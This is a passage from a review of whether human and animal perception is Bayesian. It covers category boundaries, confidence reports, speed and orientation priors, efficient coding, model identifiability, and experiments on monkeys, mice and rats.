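Using a fixed boundary reduces accuracy so little that researchers have to look at the boundaries themselves. Qamar and colleagues ruled out a fixed boundary by finding that both humans and monkeys moved their boundaries from trial to trial as the noise changed. Some of them performed nearly optimally. In the larger sample of *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025), autistic people and a comparison group also moved their boundaries, shifting them outwards as contrast fell, with no detectable difference between the groups.

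*Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (2023) explains why this task gives clearer evidence than most. In many experiments, researchers do not know the units of the internal signal, so they cannot tell whether the observer moved the boundary or the signal changed. In this task, the observer must base the decision on orientation, which researchers can measure in degrees.

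The task is much worse at excluding simple rules that depend on the noise. In the example above, a boundary of 4.8° plus 0.74 times the noise stays within about half a degree of the best one for any noise up to 10°. Someone could use this linear rule without computing a posterior. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (Adler and Ma, 2018) repeated the task with new participants. A linear rule described their choices about as well as a Bayesian observer did, and both did much better than a fixed boundary.

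### Confidence as a test of the posterior

Confidence reports can reveal more than choices do. If people compute a posterior to choose a category, they could use the same posterior to judge how likely they are to be right. Under this idea, known as the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, people may label their confidence in different ways, but someone who reports high confidence at a posterior probability of 0.9 when the image is clear should also do so at 0.9 when it is faint.

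In their first experiment, Adler and Ma asked 11 people to choose a category and rate their confidence from one to four with a single button press. Each person did 4,320 test trials, half with categories that had the same average tilt and half with categories whose averages differed. Image clarity varied unpredictably across six levels. People's confidence depended on the noise, but simple rules described it better than posterior probability did. In these rules, each boundary between confidence ratings is a linear or quadratic function of the noise.

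| Comparison of models | Total advantage of the first model across 11 people |
|---|---|
| Posterior probability against a rule that ignores noise | 2,265 |
| Linear rule against posterior probability with random errors | 1,398 |
| Quadratic rule against posterior probability with random errors | 1,167 |
| Quadratic rule against the same posterior model with wrong beliefs about one's own noise | 362 |

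The scores measure, on a logarithmic scale, how well each model predicts responses left out of the fitting. Adler and Ma count a difference of more than 5 as very strong evidence. Allowing for people misjudging their own sensory noise removed most, but not all, of the simple rule's advantage. The Bayesian model with random errors fitted worst when the images were clearest. Another version of the analysis estimated each person's noise from their choices in one task and used those values in the other, and the linear rule still did better.

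Adler and Ma regard linear and quadratic rules mainly as benchmarks that a better theory should match, and do not conclude that people literally use them. They tested many Bayesian models but acknowledge that they could not rule out every possible one.

Many earlier experiments could not have found the difference. If the stimulus varies in only one way, such as in tilt, the posterior probability of being right usually rises with the distance from the boundary, so confidence based on either quantity gives the same ratings. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, compared heuristic and Bayes-optimal confidence, and found that confidence looked more Bayesian when people gave it separately from their choice. But the linear rule again fitted better in Adler and Ma's second experiment, which also separated the two responses.

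People also seem to use slightly less information when rating their confidence than when making the choice. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a ratio that compares how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their mistakes with how well it could, given the information behind their choices. The ratio is one if no information is lost, and they found that it was close to one but significantly below it. This loss is suboptimal but does not refute the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, because people could compute the right posterior and then add random error when rating their confidence.

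Newer results are mixed. Under the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, confidence depends only on the posterior probability of the chosen answer, even when there are three or more options. Posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 should therefore produce the same confidence as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (2020) found that people's confidence instead depended on the difference in probability between the best and second-best answers. This contradicts the hypothesis, but people could still be computing posterior probabilities and using them differently.

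In *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (2024), the best model computed confidence in a Bayesian way, but from wrong estimates of how variable the evidence was. People got no feedback after each trial, which may explain why they never corrected those estimates. In *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* (2021), people judged which of four motion patterns a group of objects followed, and their confidence agreed with Bayesian predictions.

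Expectations affect confidence as well as choices. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* (2021), changing how often different tilts appeared shifted people's judgements, and their confidence shifted in the same way. They were least confident at the tilt where they found the choice hardest, even though this was no longer the true boundary, as expected if the prior had already influenced the evidence behind their confidence. The result does not show whether confidence reflects posterior probability or distance from a shifted boundary.

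### Changing the prior or the noise without practice

Adler and Ma's first experiment also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new levels of noise. People learned the categories with feedback on only the clearest images, then judged much fainter ones without trial-by-trial feedback. They still shifted their category boundaries as the noise changed, so they could not have learned a separate boundary for each level from feedback in the experiment. They might have extended a rule they already knew, such as requiring a larger tilt when an image looks faint.

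For priors, the evidence depends on how people learn about them. In the courtyard task described earlier, Acerbi and colleagues displayed a different prior on every trial, so people could not have learned one fixed conversion from the ball's position to a response. Their responses still agreed qualitatively with Bayesian predictions. In Kiryakova and colleagues' octopus task, people had to learn two priors from experience, and they adjusted properly to a new noise level only if the researchers told them that the priors differed in width. People may therefore be better at using a prior than at learning how wide it is. But a visible prior could also encourage them to reason deliberately about where to point, in a way that may have little to do with ordinary perception.

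Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) compared several general models of perceptual decisions, and none fitted people's decisions in every task. One of the more successful models used only the single best estimate for each possible answer instead of a whole distribution. Most of the experiments also don't establish whether people store the prior separately from the rule they use to respond.

The task with two categories of equal average tilt could help to settle this. After people had practised with categories whose standard deviations were 3° and 12°, an experimenter could tell them that the narrow category now had a standard deviation of 6°, show them examples from it, and give no feedback on their choices. The best boundary would move from 6.6° to 8.8° when the noise is 3°, but only from 12.6° to 13.4° when the noise is 10°. A Bayesian observer who had understood the new category would make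 both changes immediately. Someone who kept their old linear rule would make neither, and someone who moved all their boundaries outwards by the same amount would get at least one wrong.

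## Are the assumed priors measured or fitted afterwards?

In the experiments on time intervals and moving dots, the experimenter chose the prior. Most illusions depend on expectations that people bring to the laboratory, and the main evidence for such an expectation is often the illusion it is meant to explain. In *Asymmetries in Perception of 3D Orientation*, Dobbins and Grossmann (2010) studied the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that people can see in two orientations. In the first second or so, people almost always saw it as if from above. Dobbins and Grossmann connected this with everyday experience, in which most objects sit on surfaces below eye level. That is plausible, but if people had seen the cube from below, a researcher could have pointed to things above eye level, such as branches and ceilings. Researchers can better answer the charge of telling just-so stories by measuring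 how common each state of the world is, or by using a prior inferred from one set of judgements to predict another.

### A preference for slow speeds

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained a group of illusions by assuming that people expect slow motion. The illusions arise because a moving straight edge is ambiguous. If its ends are out of sight, sliding it along its own length changes nothing in the image, so an observer can measure only its motion perpendicular to itself. Two edges with different slants remove the ambiguity, because only one velocity is compatible with both. Yet when a narrow, slanted rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fatter rhombus seems to move horizontally at both contrasts. Earlier theories had a separate rule for each percept but no good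 reason for people to switch between rules.

Weiss and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise in the measurements and a Gaussian prior centred on zero speed. Suppose the perpendiculars to the narrow rhombus's sides point 40° and 60° above the horizontal, and each pair of sides supplies one measurement. The most probable direction of motion is 4° above the horizontal if the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, and 35° above if it is half. The two measurements are so similar that they hardly restrict motion along the rhombus's length, and the prior makes the slowest motion that roughly fits them more probable. For a fat rhombus, with perpendiculars at 10° and 90°, the higher noise level changes the direction by only 2°.

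The model has one adjustable value, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues set it by hand for each experiment, but no value would have made the model predict that people judge narrow rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint rhombuses more accurately than clear ones. The model also accounted for several illusions with overlapping gratings, and for the finding that faint gratings look slower than clear ones. It could not have explained the opposite illusions, which answers part of the critics' charge. But the prior itself was an assumption, and Weiss and colleagues said they had no direct evidence for it.

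Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, tried to recover the prior from people's judgements. If the prior changes smoothly, the average error in an estimate is approximately

bias = σ² × slope of the log prior

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The variability of a person's choices reveals σ, and the bias then reveals the slope. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale of speed, σ is 0.2 for a clear grating and 0.4 for a faint one, and that the faint one looks slower by 0.12, or about 11%. The squared values are 0.04 and 0.16, so the slope is −0.12/(0.16 − 0.04), or −1. Repeating this at other speeds and adding up the slopes gives the whole prior.

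Five people watched pairs of moving gratings and chose the faster one, with 80 trials for each of 72 combinations of speed and contrast. The priors recovered from their choices were all highest at the slowest speed and fell steadily, but gave fast speeds much more probability than a Gaussian would. The Gaussian model of Weiss and colleagues fitted far worse, for some people hardly better than random guessing. The model used to recover the priors had 18 adjustable values per person and described the choices almost as well as 72 separate curves with 144 adjustable values in total.

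The model compresses the data more than an explanation invented after the fact would. However, Stocker and Simoncelli could not check the recovered priors against natural speeds, which are hard to measure because the speed of an image on the retina depends on movements of the eyes, head and body as well as of objects. They also said that a proper validation would use each person's recovered prior to predict that person's judgements in a different motion task.

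### Faint patterns that look faster

A prior for slow speeds cannot make anything look faster. In *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, Hassan and Hammett (2015) asked five people to compare gratings of 10% and 70% contrast, whose bars passed a given point 2, 4, 8 or 16 times per second. On a bright display, the lower-contrast grating looked slower at rates up to 8 per second but faster at 16. When dark filters reduced the light to a tenth, it looked slower by a smaller amount at the low rates, no longer looked slower at 8 per second, and looked faster by a larger amount at 16.

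Stocker and Simoncelli had not seen this reversal in their own data, but they had noted that a prior that rises again at high speeds could fit it. Critics complain about this kind of adjustment, and it would not fully explain the reversal. As long as faint gratings are noisier than clear ones, the direction of the bias in the formula above depends only on whether the prior is rising or falling. The reversal should therefore occur at the speed where the prior stops falling, whatever the light level. To explain why the reversal moved, a Bayesian would have to add something else, such as a different prior for dim scenes.

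Hassan and Hammett found the reversal with gratings that moved no faster than 8° per second, whereas Stocker and Simoncelli found none up to 12° per second, using patterns with mostly broader bars. This suggests that the reversal depends on how many bars pass a point each second rather than on speed itself. That fits the account Hassan and Hammett prefer, in which the brain judges speed by comparing the activity of two channels, one more sensitive to slow flicker and the other to fast flicker. In this account, lowering the contrast or the light level weakens the two channels unequally, which changes the apparent speed without any prior.

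People in Hassan and Hammett's experiment distinguished speeds about as well with faint gratings as with clear ones. If the perception of speed is no noisier for faint gratings, a Bayesian model does not predict that they will look slower. But the experiment had only five participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and Stocker and Simoncelli found more noise at low contrast.

Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, tested the assumption about noise more directly. They paired a clear grating with a faint one and adjusted the speed of one of them. If contrast affected only the noise, the discrimination threshold should be the same whichever grating they adjusted, since both contribute noise, but it was larger when they adjusted the faint one. They suggest that perceived speed rises less steeply with real speed at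 low contrast. The result is not decisive, because a Gaussian prior centred on zero would also make perceived speed rise less steeply, by pulling fast estimates down more than slow ones.

### Edges in photographs

Researchers can measure the orientation of edges much more easily than the speed of images on the retina. In 2011 Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli compared people's priors about orientation with the orientations of edges in the world. Five people saw two arrays of small striped patches and judged whether the average tilt of one was clockwise or anticlockwise of the other. In a clean array all the patches had the same tilt, and in a scattered array the tilts had a standard deviation of about 22°.

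The researchers estimated the noise from comparisons between arrays of the same kind, and the prior from comparisons between a clean array and a scattered one. People saw the scattered array as up to 12° closer to vertical or horizontal than a clean array with the same average tilt. The estimated priors peaked at vertical and horizontal, as did the distribution of edge orientations in a large collection of photographs of natural scenes. The peaks and troughs of the priors were similar in height to those of the photographs' distribution.

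They then used the distribution from the photographs as a fixed prior in the model. It predicted the pooled judgements of all five people better than the prior recovered from those same judgements. A flat prior failed, predicting either no bias or a small one in the wrong direction. This is the best reply to the charge that researchers invent priors to fit the data, because the photographs could easily have yielded a different distribution.

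The match was closest for natural scenes, not for photographs of buildings or mixed scenes, although many people now spend most of their time among buildings. Girshick and colleagues suggested that the prior may have adapted over a very long time. The choice of photographs could be adjusted to improve the match, but this freedom is small because vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in both natural and built scenes. These edges are also over-represented in images that no photographer chose to take. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites recordings from infants' own viewpoint in which this was already true at three weeks of age.

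### Biases in the wrong direction

Some biases shift judgements away from what people expect. When people adjust a clean line to match the tilt of a pattern, they usually exaggerate the tilt. Stocker discusses this bias away from common orientations. In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect the larger one to weigh more. With a symmetrical likelihood and a single-peaked prior, a Bayesian estimate moves towards the peak, so these biases look like evidence against Bayes.

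Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, argue that the symmetrical likelihood is the mistake. They had derived the argument three years earlier in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, and it has four steps:

1. Neurons can produce only a limited amount of activity, so an efficient brain spends more of it on common stimuli. If it maximizes the information that neurons carry, the noise σ at each stimulus value is inversely proportional to that value's prior probability.
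2. Replace each value by its percentile, the percentage of stimuli that lie below it. On this scale all values are equally common, and the noise is the same everywhere and symmetrical.
3. Convert the percentiles back into the original units. Rare values are spread out, so a given range of percentiles covers a longer stretch there. The likelihood therefore has a long tail on the side away from the prior's peak.
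4. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of the posterior, and the long tail pulls this average away from the peak.

For example, a quantity might follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that values near 0 are the most common. An observer's measurement falls at the 60th percentile, which is 0.92. If the true value is equally likely to be at the 40th, 60th or 80th percentile (0.51, 0.92 or 1.61), the observer's estimate is the average of those three values, 1.01. The estimate is farther from the peak at 0 than the measurement, even though the observer used the correct prior.

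The prior still pulls estimates towards its peak, but the uneven precision pushes them away more strongly. When the noise is small, the average bias is approximately

bias = σ² × slope of the log prior + slope of σ²

Stocker and Simoncelli's formula includes only the first part, which is enough if the noise hardly changes from one value to the next. When σ is inversely proportional to the prior, the second part is twice as large as the first and has the opposite sign, so the overall bias is away from the prior's peak.

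Noise in the stimulus has a different effect from noise in the nervous system. Scattering the tilts of the patches widens the likelihood equally on both sides, which strengthens the pull of the prior without adding to the push. For the exponential prior in the table, the pull equals the total variance and the push equals twice the variance of the internal noise.

| Noise at the stimulus value | Pull towards the peak | Push away from it | Overall bias |
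|---|---|---|---|
| Internal noise of 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 away |
| Internal noise of 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 away |
| Internal noise of 0.2 and stimulus noise of 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 towards |

The two findings on orientation are compatible, though they seem to conflict. People see tilted patterns as further from vertical than they are, but scattering the orientations of the patches weakens this bias. An array with scattered orientations therefore looks closer to vertical than a uniform one, as Girshick and colleagues found. Wei and Stocker reproduced both findings using the distribution of edges in photographs as the prior. Their model also implies that about 1.5 times as many neurons should respond best to vertical or horizontal edges as to oblique ones, close to the ratio other researchers had found in cats and monkeys.

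The account also implies the relationship between biases and discrimination thresholds mentioned earlier, which experimenters can test without knowing the prior. The bias at each value should be proportional to the slope of the squared threshold. People distinguish tilts best near vertical and worst near 45°. The threshold rises between these angles, so tilts there should look further from vertical than they are. At 45° the threshold stops rising, so the bias should vanish.

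Other evidence supports the assumption about precision. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* estimated how precisely people encode each orientation, first from their judgements and then from their neural responses. By both estimates, precision was highest around vertical and horizontal, which are also the most common edge orientations in photographs.

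*Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding* (Bays, 2024) bases its explanation of the size-weight illusion on the strong correlation between the sizes and weights of everyday objects. If people encode common combinations of size and weight most precisely, their estimates should move away from those combinations, so a small object that is heavier than usual for its size should feel heavier still. This explanation replaces an expectation that predicts the wrong illusion with a correlation that anyone can measure with a ruler and scales.

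Wei and Stocker present their theory as an answer to Bowers and Davis, because the prior determines the likelihood and the researcher can no longer choose the two separately. But the researcher must still choose a definition of efficient coding, and Wei and Stocker acknowledge that other definitions may lead to different results. The theory also allows biases both toward the prior and away from it, so the direction of a bias alone doesn't test the theory.

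Hahn and Wei (2022), in *A unifying theory explains seemingly contradicting biases in perceptual estimation*, model bias as the sum of attraction to the prior, repulsion from values that people encode precisely, and a shift away from the ends of the possible range. They apply the model to orientation, colour and magnitude. With three components a researcher could fit almost any bias, so the theory is most convincing where discrimination thresholds determine the repulsion independently. Tomić, Lengyel and Bays (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding as a theory of perception*, review behavioural and neural evidence from the first decade of Bayesian efficient coding. They judge the theory powerful and say that recent extensions have dealt with some of its early limitations.

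### Different priors, identical behaviour

A model can fit the data perfectly and still have the wrong prior, because different combinations of prior and loss can predict the same estimates, as in the two-choice task. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) point out in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* that the best response depends only on the product of prior, likelihood and loss.

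Suppose an object moves at a speed of either 1 or 3, and a measurement is equally probable under both. One observer believes the slow speed is three times as common as the fast one and wants to minimize squared error. This observer's best estimate is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3, or 1.5. Another observer believes both speeds are equally common, but considers any given error three times as bad when the true speed is the slow one. The best estimate is again 1.5. The two observers would also give the same estimate after any other measurement, however noisy, so no experiment on their estimates could tell them apart.

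In practice, researchers rule out such cases by restricting the loss function, for example by assuming it depends only on the size and direction of the error. Even then, responses measured at a single noise level can have two explanations, as the next table shows. The first observer has a prior for slow speeds whose logarithm has a slope of −1. The second has a flat prior but considers overestimates about 1.4 times as bad as underestimates of the same size, which lowers the best estimate by 0.2σ.

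| Noise (σ) | Bias from the slow-speed prior | Bias from the unequal losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.12 |

The observers are indistinguishable at the lowest noise level but differ at the others, because the bias from the prior grows with the square of the noise, while the bias from the losses grows only in proportion to it. If people compare two stimuli instead of estimating one, the experimenter can measure only differences between biases, and so needs three noise levels instead of two.

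Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, showed mathematically that this approach works quite generally. If the loss function is known, behaviour can reveal both the prior and how precisely the observer encodes each stimulus. If it is unknown, the prior and the loss function can be confused, but data from several levels of internal or stimulus noise can separate them. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2025) presents the result as a correction to earlier, more pessimistic research, and supports it with simulations and published data. The result cannot apply to losses that vary freely with the state of the world, since more noise would not distinguish the two observers who both answered 1.5.

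Acerbi and colleagues tested whether a realistic experiment could recover an observer's priors by simulating the task in which people reproduce time intervals, with 500 trials in each of two ranges. The recovered priors were usually too narrow, because noise in measuring the interval was hard to distinguish from noise in pressing the key. Running all 1,000 trials in a single range helped only slightly, but measuring the key-press noise separately removed most of the problem. The shape of the loss function was also hard to recover. Acerbi and colleagues therefore call for more checks on claims about which loss function people use in this task, such as Jazayeri and Shadlen's conclusion that people report the posterior mean.

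Their simulations of speed perception were more encouraging. Two levels of contrast were enough to recover the shape of the slow-speed prior fairly accurately, even when the analysis did not assume that observers knew their own noise. But the simulated observers reported speeds instead of choosing the faster of two gratings, and they were programmed to be Bayesian. If real people judge speed by comparing two flicker channels, the same analysis would still produce a curve that looks like a prior.

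### Priors with independent support

The prior for vertical and horizontal edges has the best support, because researchers measured it in photographs and it predicts biases in both directions. The assumption that light comes from above also has independent support, since sunlight comes from above and the experiment by Adams, Graf and Ernst described earlier showed that experience with touch can change the assumed direction.

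The evidence for a slow-speed prior is mixed. This single assumption explains many illusions at low speeds, but nobody has shown that the recovered curves match the speeds people actually encounter, and the reversal at high flicker rates needs another explanation. Hassan and Hammett report that a model combining a slow-speed prior with two flicker channels fit people's judgements better than the prior alone, though it needed ten adjustable values. Researchers could measure natural speeds with a head-mounted camera and an eye tracker, and use them to fix the prior in advance. They could then measure each person's noise at several contrasts and predict how much slower or faster each grating should look.

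## How close animals come to the optimum

Experimenters can control what animals have learned much more than they can with people, who bring their own expectations to the laboratory. Experimenters can also test one animal tens of thousands of times while recording from its neurons. But animals learn these tasks through long rewarded practice, so memorized responses to each stimulus are harder to rule out in animals than in people who get no feedback.

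### Monkeys judging which way they are moving

The closest animal counterpart to the human work on cue combination concerns heading, the direction in which an observer is moving. In 2008 Yong Gu, Dora Angelaki and Greg DeAngelis had monkeys report with an eye movement whether they were heading slightly to the left or right of straight ahead. On some trials only the platform carrying the monkeys moved, so they had to rely on the vestibular system, the organs of balance in the inner ear. On others the platform stayed still and moving dots on a screen simulated the motion. On the rest the monkeys had both cues.

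The researchers adjusted the dots until vision and balance were about equally reliable. *Visual–Vestibular Integration for Self-Motion Perception* (2012), a review from the same group, gives one monkey's discrimination thresholds as 3.5° with balance alone, 3.6° with vision alone and 2.3° with both. Optimal combination predicts 2.5°, so the monkey did slightly better than the ideal observer, presumably because of measurement error. Using only the better sense, or switching between them, would have left the threshold at about 3.5°. The other monkey's results were also close to the prediction. But when the senses are equally reliable, plain averaging also predicts 2.5°, so the experiment could not show that the monkeys took reliability into account.

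In 2009, Christopher Fetsch and colleagues tested whether monkeys and people weight vision and balance by their reliability. They varied the proportion of dots that moved together and introduced small conflicts between the two senses. Monkeys relied more on vision when more of the dots moved together, and they changed the weights from one trial to the next. However, some monkeys and some people gave balance more weight than its reliability justified, especially when vision was poor. Fetsch's group suggested that the monkeys' earlier training on the moving platform might explain this. If so, the monkeys weighted their senses by reliability but misjudged how reliable each one was.

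Monkeys that match the predicted threshold when visual and vestibular cues start together may still leave some information unused. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that macaques judged heading better when the visual motion started 250 to 500 milliseconds before the platform's motion than when the two started together. A lead of 750 milliseconds did not help, and neither did starting the visual motion after the platform's. The usual formula for predicting the threshold does not account for timing. The shorter lead probably helps because vestibular signals follow acceleration, while visual signals follow speed, which peaks later, so starting the visual motion early aligns the two signals.

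Zaidel, Turner and Angelaki (2011), in *Multisensory calibration is independent of cue reliability*, found that reliability also has little effect on how monkeys and people correct a lasting disagreement between the senses. Ignoring reliability need not be a mistake here, because a precise sense can still be biased, which makes reliability a poor guide to which sense needs correcting.

### Neurons that share the monkeys' bias

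Gu and colleagues recorded from the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), a region of visual cortex that also receives vestibular signals. About 60% of its neurons respond selectively to direction of movement in both vision and balance. These neurons are called "congruent" if they respond most strongly to the same direction in both senses, and "opposite" if the two directions are roughly 180° apart.

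To compare neurons with monkeys, the researchers calculated the smallest difference in heading that an ideal observer could detect from one neuron's firing. With both cues present, congruent neurons became more sensitive by about as much as optimal combination predicts, while opposite neurons became less sensitive. When a congruent neuron happened to fire more than usual for a given heading, the monkey tended to choose the direction that neuron responded to most strongly. The researchers found no significant relationship of this kind for opposite neurons. The purpose of opposite neurons is uncertain, but they may help to separate the animal's own movement from the movement of objects.

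Fetsch (2012), in *Neural correlates of reliability-based cue weighting during multisensory integration*, estimated heading from many MSTd neurons together while the reliability of the dots varied at random. The estimates closely predicted the weights the monkeys used, including their modest departures from the optimum. The shared departures are more informative than the shared improvement from combining cues, because any region with a good heading signal would improve with a second cue. An unrelated region would be unlikely to share the monkeys' particular bias, unless a region that makes the decision sends signals back to it.

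Experiments that interfere with MSTd give mixed evidence about its role in combining the senses. The abstract *Getting a sense of direction* reported that chemically silencing the area impaired heading judgements, and took this as support for that role. *Temporal and spatial properties of vestibular signals for perception of self-motion*, a later review, notes that stimulating or silencing MSTd strongly affects judgements based on vision but has no significant effect on those based on balance. Silencing a different region, the parieto-insular vestibular cortex, does impair judgements based on balance. MSTd's neurons may therefore reflect the combined estimate even if the brain forms it partly or mainly elsewhere.

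### Mice learning where a stimulus will appear

The largest test of whether animals learn a prior comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trains mice on one standard task. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed 139 of these mice. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a delay.

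After the first 90 trials of a session, the probability that the patch would appear on the right was either 0.2 or 0.8, and it switched between these values every 20 to 100 trials without a signal. The patch's contrast varied from 100% to zero. On zero-contrast trials the mouse saw nothing, but the computer still assigned a correct side using the current odds, so only knowledge of those odds could help it choose. The table compares the mice with several strategies on these trials.

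| Strategy on blank trials | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guess | 50% |
| What the mice did | 58.7% |
| Choose each side with the probability that the Bayes-optimal prior gives it | 61.1% |
| Always choose the side that the Bayes-optimal prior favours | about 68–74% |
| Know the true odds and always choose the more common side | 80% |

The Bayes-optimal prior is the best estimate of the odds that an observer who fully understood the task could form from the stimuli so far. Findling and colleagues compared the mice with an observer who samples from this prior, and the mice achieved 78% of that observer's improvement over guessing. But sampling is less accurate than always choosing the more probable side, as the earlier example of deciding from a single draw showed. Since the Bayes-optimal prior stays between 0.2 and 0.8, an average accuracy of 61.1% for sampling implies roughly 68 to 74% for always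 choosing the more probable side. The mice achieved less than half of the improvement over guessing that this better strategy would give.

The stricter comparison is somewhat unfair to the mice, because they could not tell a blank screen from a very faint patch. Noise in a mouse's visual system will sometimes resemble a patch on the less likely side, and an ideal observer with the same noise would then sometimes choose that side. The right benchmark depends on how noisy the mouse's vision is, and probably lies between the two benchmarks used here.

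Mice also adjusted to switches more slowly than they could have. After a switch, their accuracy on blank trials fell and then recovered with a decay constant of 4.97 trials, compared with 2.43 trials for the sampling observer. The decay constant is the number of trials it takes for the shortfall in accuracy to shrink to 37% of its initial size.

### An average of past actions

Findling and colleagues fitted several models to the choices of the 107 mice with at least two sessions. A running average fitted most mice best, as in Norton and colleagues' ellipse task, but the mice averaged their own recent actions, whereas the people in that task averaged the correct categories. The typical fitted decay constant was 5.45 trials, so each new action moved a mouse's average about 17% of the way towards that action. In people, each new category moved the average about 20% of the way.

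A mouse that bases its expectations on an average of its past actions wastes information. After a wrong turn, it can tell from the burst of noise that the patch was on the other side. A Bayes-optimal observer would use that information, as would a mouse that kept a running average of stimuli, but an average of actions shifts towards the side the mouse wrongly chose. A mouse relying on its past actions should therefore do worse on a blank trial after an error than after a correct response, and the mice did. They also adjusted their expectations to their own recent choices during the first 90 trials, when both sides were equally likely.

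Despite this flaw, the rule performed only 1.9% worse than the Bayes-optimal version in simulations, and the mice's decay constant was close to the best one for a rule of this kind. The difference is small because mice usually see the patch and choose correctly, so their actions are a fairly accurate record of where the patches have been.

### Signals of the prior across the mouse brain

To find out where the brain keeps this expectation, Findling and colleagues tried to predict the Bayes-optimal prior from recordings in 242 brain regions, using half a second of activity that ended shortly before the patch appeared. Neural activity and the prior both drift slowly and can correlate by coincidence, so they repeated the analysis with priors calculated from invented stimulus sequences. They then checked whether they could predict the real prior better than at least 95% of the invented ones.

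By this test, 73 regions (30.2%) carried information about the prior, when chance would produce about 12. A stricter analysis that also used images of activity across the surface of the cortex left 58 regions, or 24%. They included areas involved in decisions and movement, but also the primary visual cortex and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. The signals were mostly weak. Most regions accounted on average for less than 10% of the variation in the prior, although in one session 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, accounted for 28%.

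Neurons still carried information about the prior after the researchers subtracted whatever they could predict from the mouse's movements. The same was true in visual areas after they subtracted the effect of eye position. These checks matter because a mouse that expects a patch on the right might lean or look that way, and neurons might respond to the posture instead of the expectation. In 38% of the sessions with usable video, the researchers could predict the prior from the animal's body.

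Neural activity matched the average of past actions better than it matched the Bayes-optimal prior. The expectation the researchers decoded from the neurons depended on the last five or six actions and, like the mice themselves, was less accurate after errors. In sessions where a mouse's choices depended on a longer history, its neural activity tended to as well, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.49 in the two kinds of recording. But Findling and colleagues could not say which individual brain regions carried the action average, because a valid test would require an exact model of how mice choose.

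These results fit the heuristic view best, since the mice's choices and neural activity both followed a simple rule that ignores useful information. Supporters of near-optimal perception can point to the 1.9% loss, and Findling and colleagues describe the mice's use of expectations as nearly optimal. The case for approximate Bayesian inference is that the average affected the mice's choices most on blank trials and hardly at all when the patch was clear, as Bayes's rule requires of a prior. But a learned bias towards one side would produce much the same pattern, because a clear image would outweigh it. The critics' warning about labels also applies here, since the Bayes-optimal prior could be decoded from nearly a third of the regions even though the mice probably never computed it. This was possible because a cruder quantity closely resembles that prior.

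Findling and colleagues found that the signal is widespread and flows in both directions between regions, which they see as support for models in which inference takes place throughout the brain, not only where decisions form. One could also call the signal attention in visual areas and movement preparation in motor areas. They reply that the name matters less than the signal's properties, such as its ability to predict choices on blank trials. That is a fair defence of calling it an expectation, but the visual cortex could receive an expectation without using it to compute a posterior.

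### Rats that seem to beat the ideal observer

In 2012 David Raposo and colleagues trained rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both came at a high or a low rate. The rats were more precise with both senses than with either alone, and sometimes more precise than the optimal prediction. In 2018 Nader Nikbakht and colleagues also reported a larger gain than predicted, in rats that judged the orientation of a grating by sight, touch or both. Since no observer can outperform an ideal observer with the same information, results like these mean that something is wrong with the prediction.

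Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, traced the problem to lapses, which are errors that animals make even when the stimulus is obvious. With 17 rats and 347,537 trials of the clicks-and-flashes task, they fitted the proportion of "high" responses as

P(high) = g + (1 − g − h) · Φ[(rate − boundary)/σ]

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve, σ is the sensory noise, and g and h are the lapse rates for low and high stimuli. The lapse rates added up to 0.17 for flashes and 0.21 for clicks, but only 0.06 for both together.

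Ignoring lapses can make a rat that combines its senses optimally appear to do better than the optimum. Suppose that a rat has a noise level of 2 events per second with each sense alone and combines the two perfectly, for a noise level of 1.41. Suppose also that its lapse rates add up to 0.2 with one sense and 0.06 with both. An experimenter who ignored lapses and worked from the rat's accuracy at 2 events per second above the boundary would infer noise levels of 2.67 for each sense and 1.59 for both. Optimally combining two senses with noise levels of 2.67 would give 1.89, so the rat's noise with both senses would appear to be 16% below the optimum.

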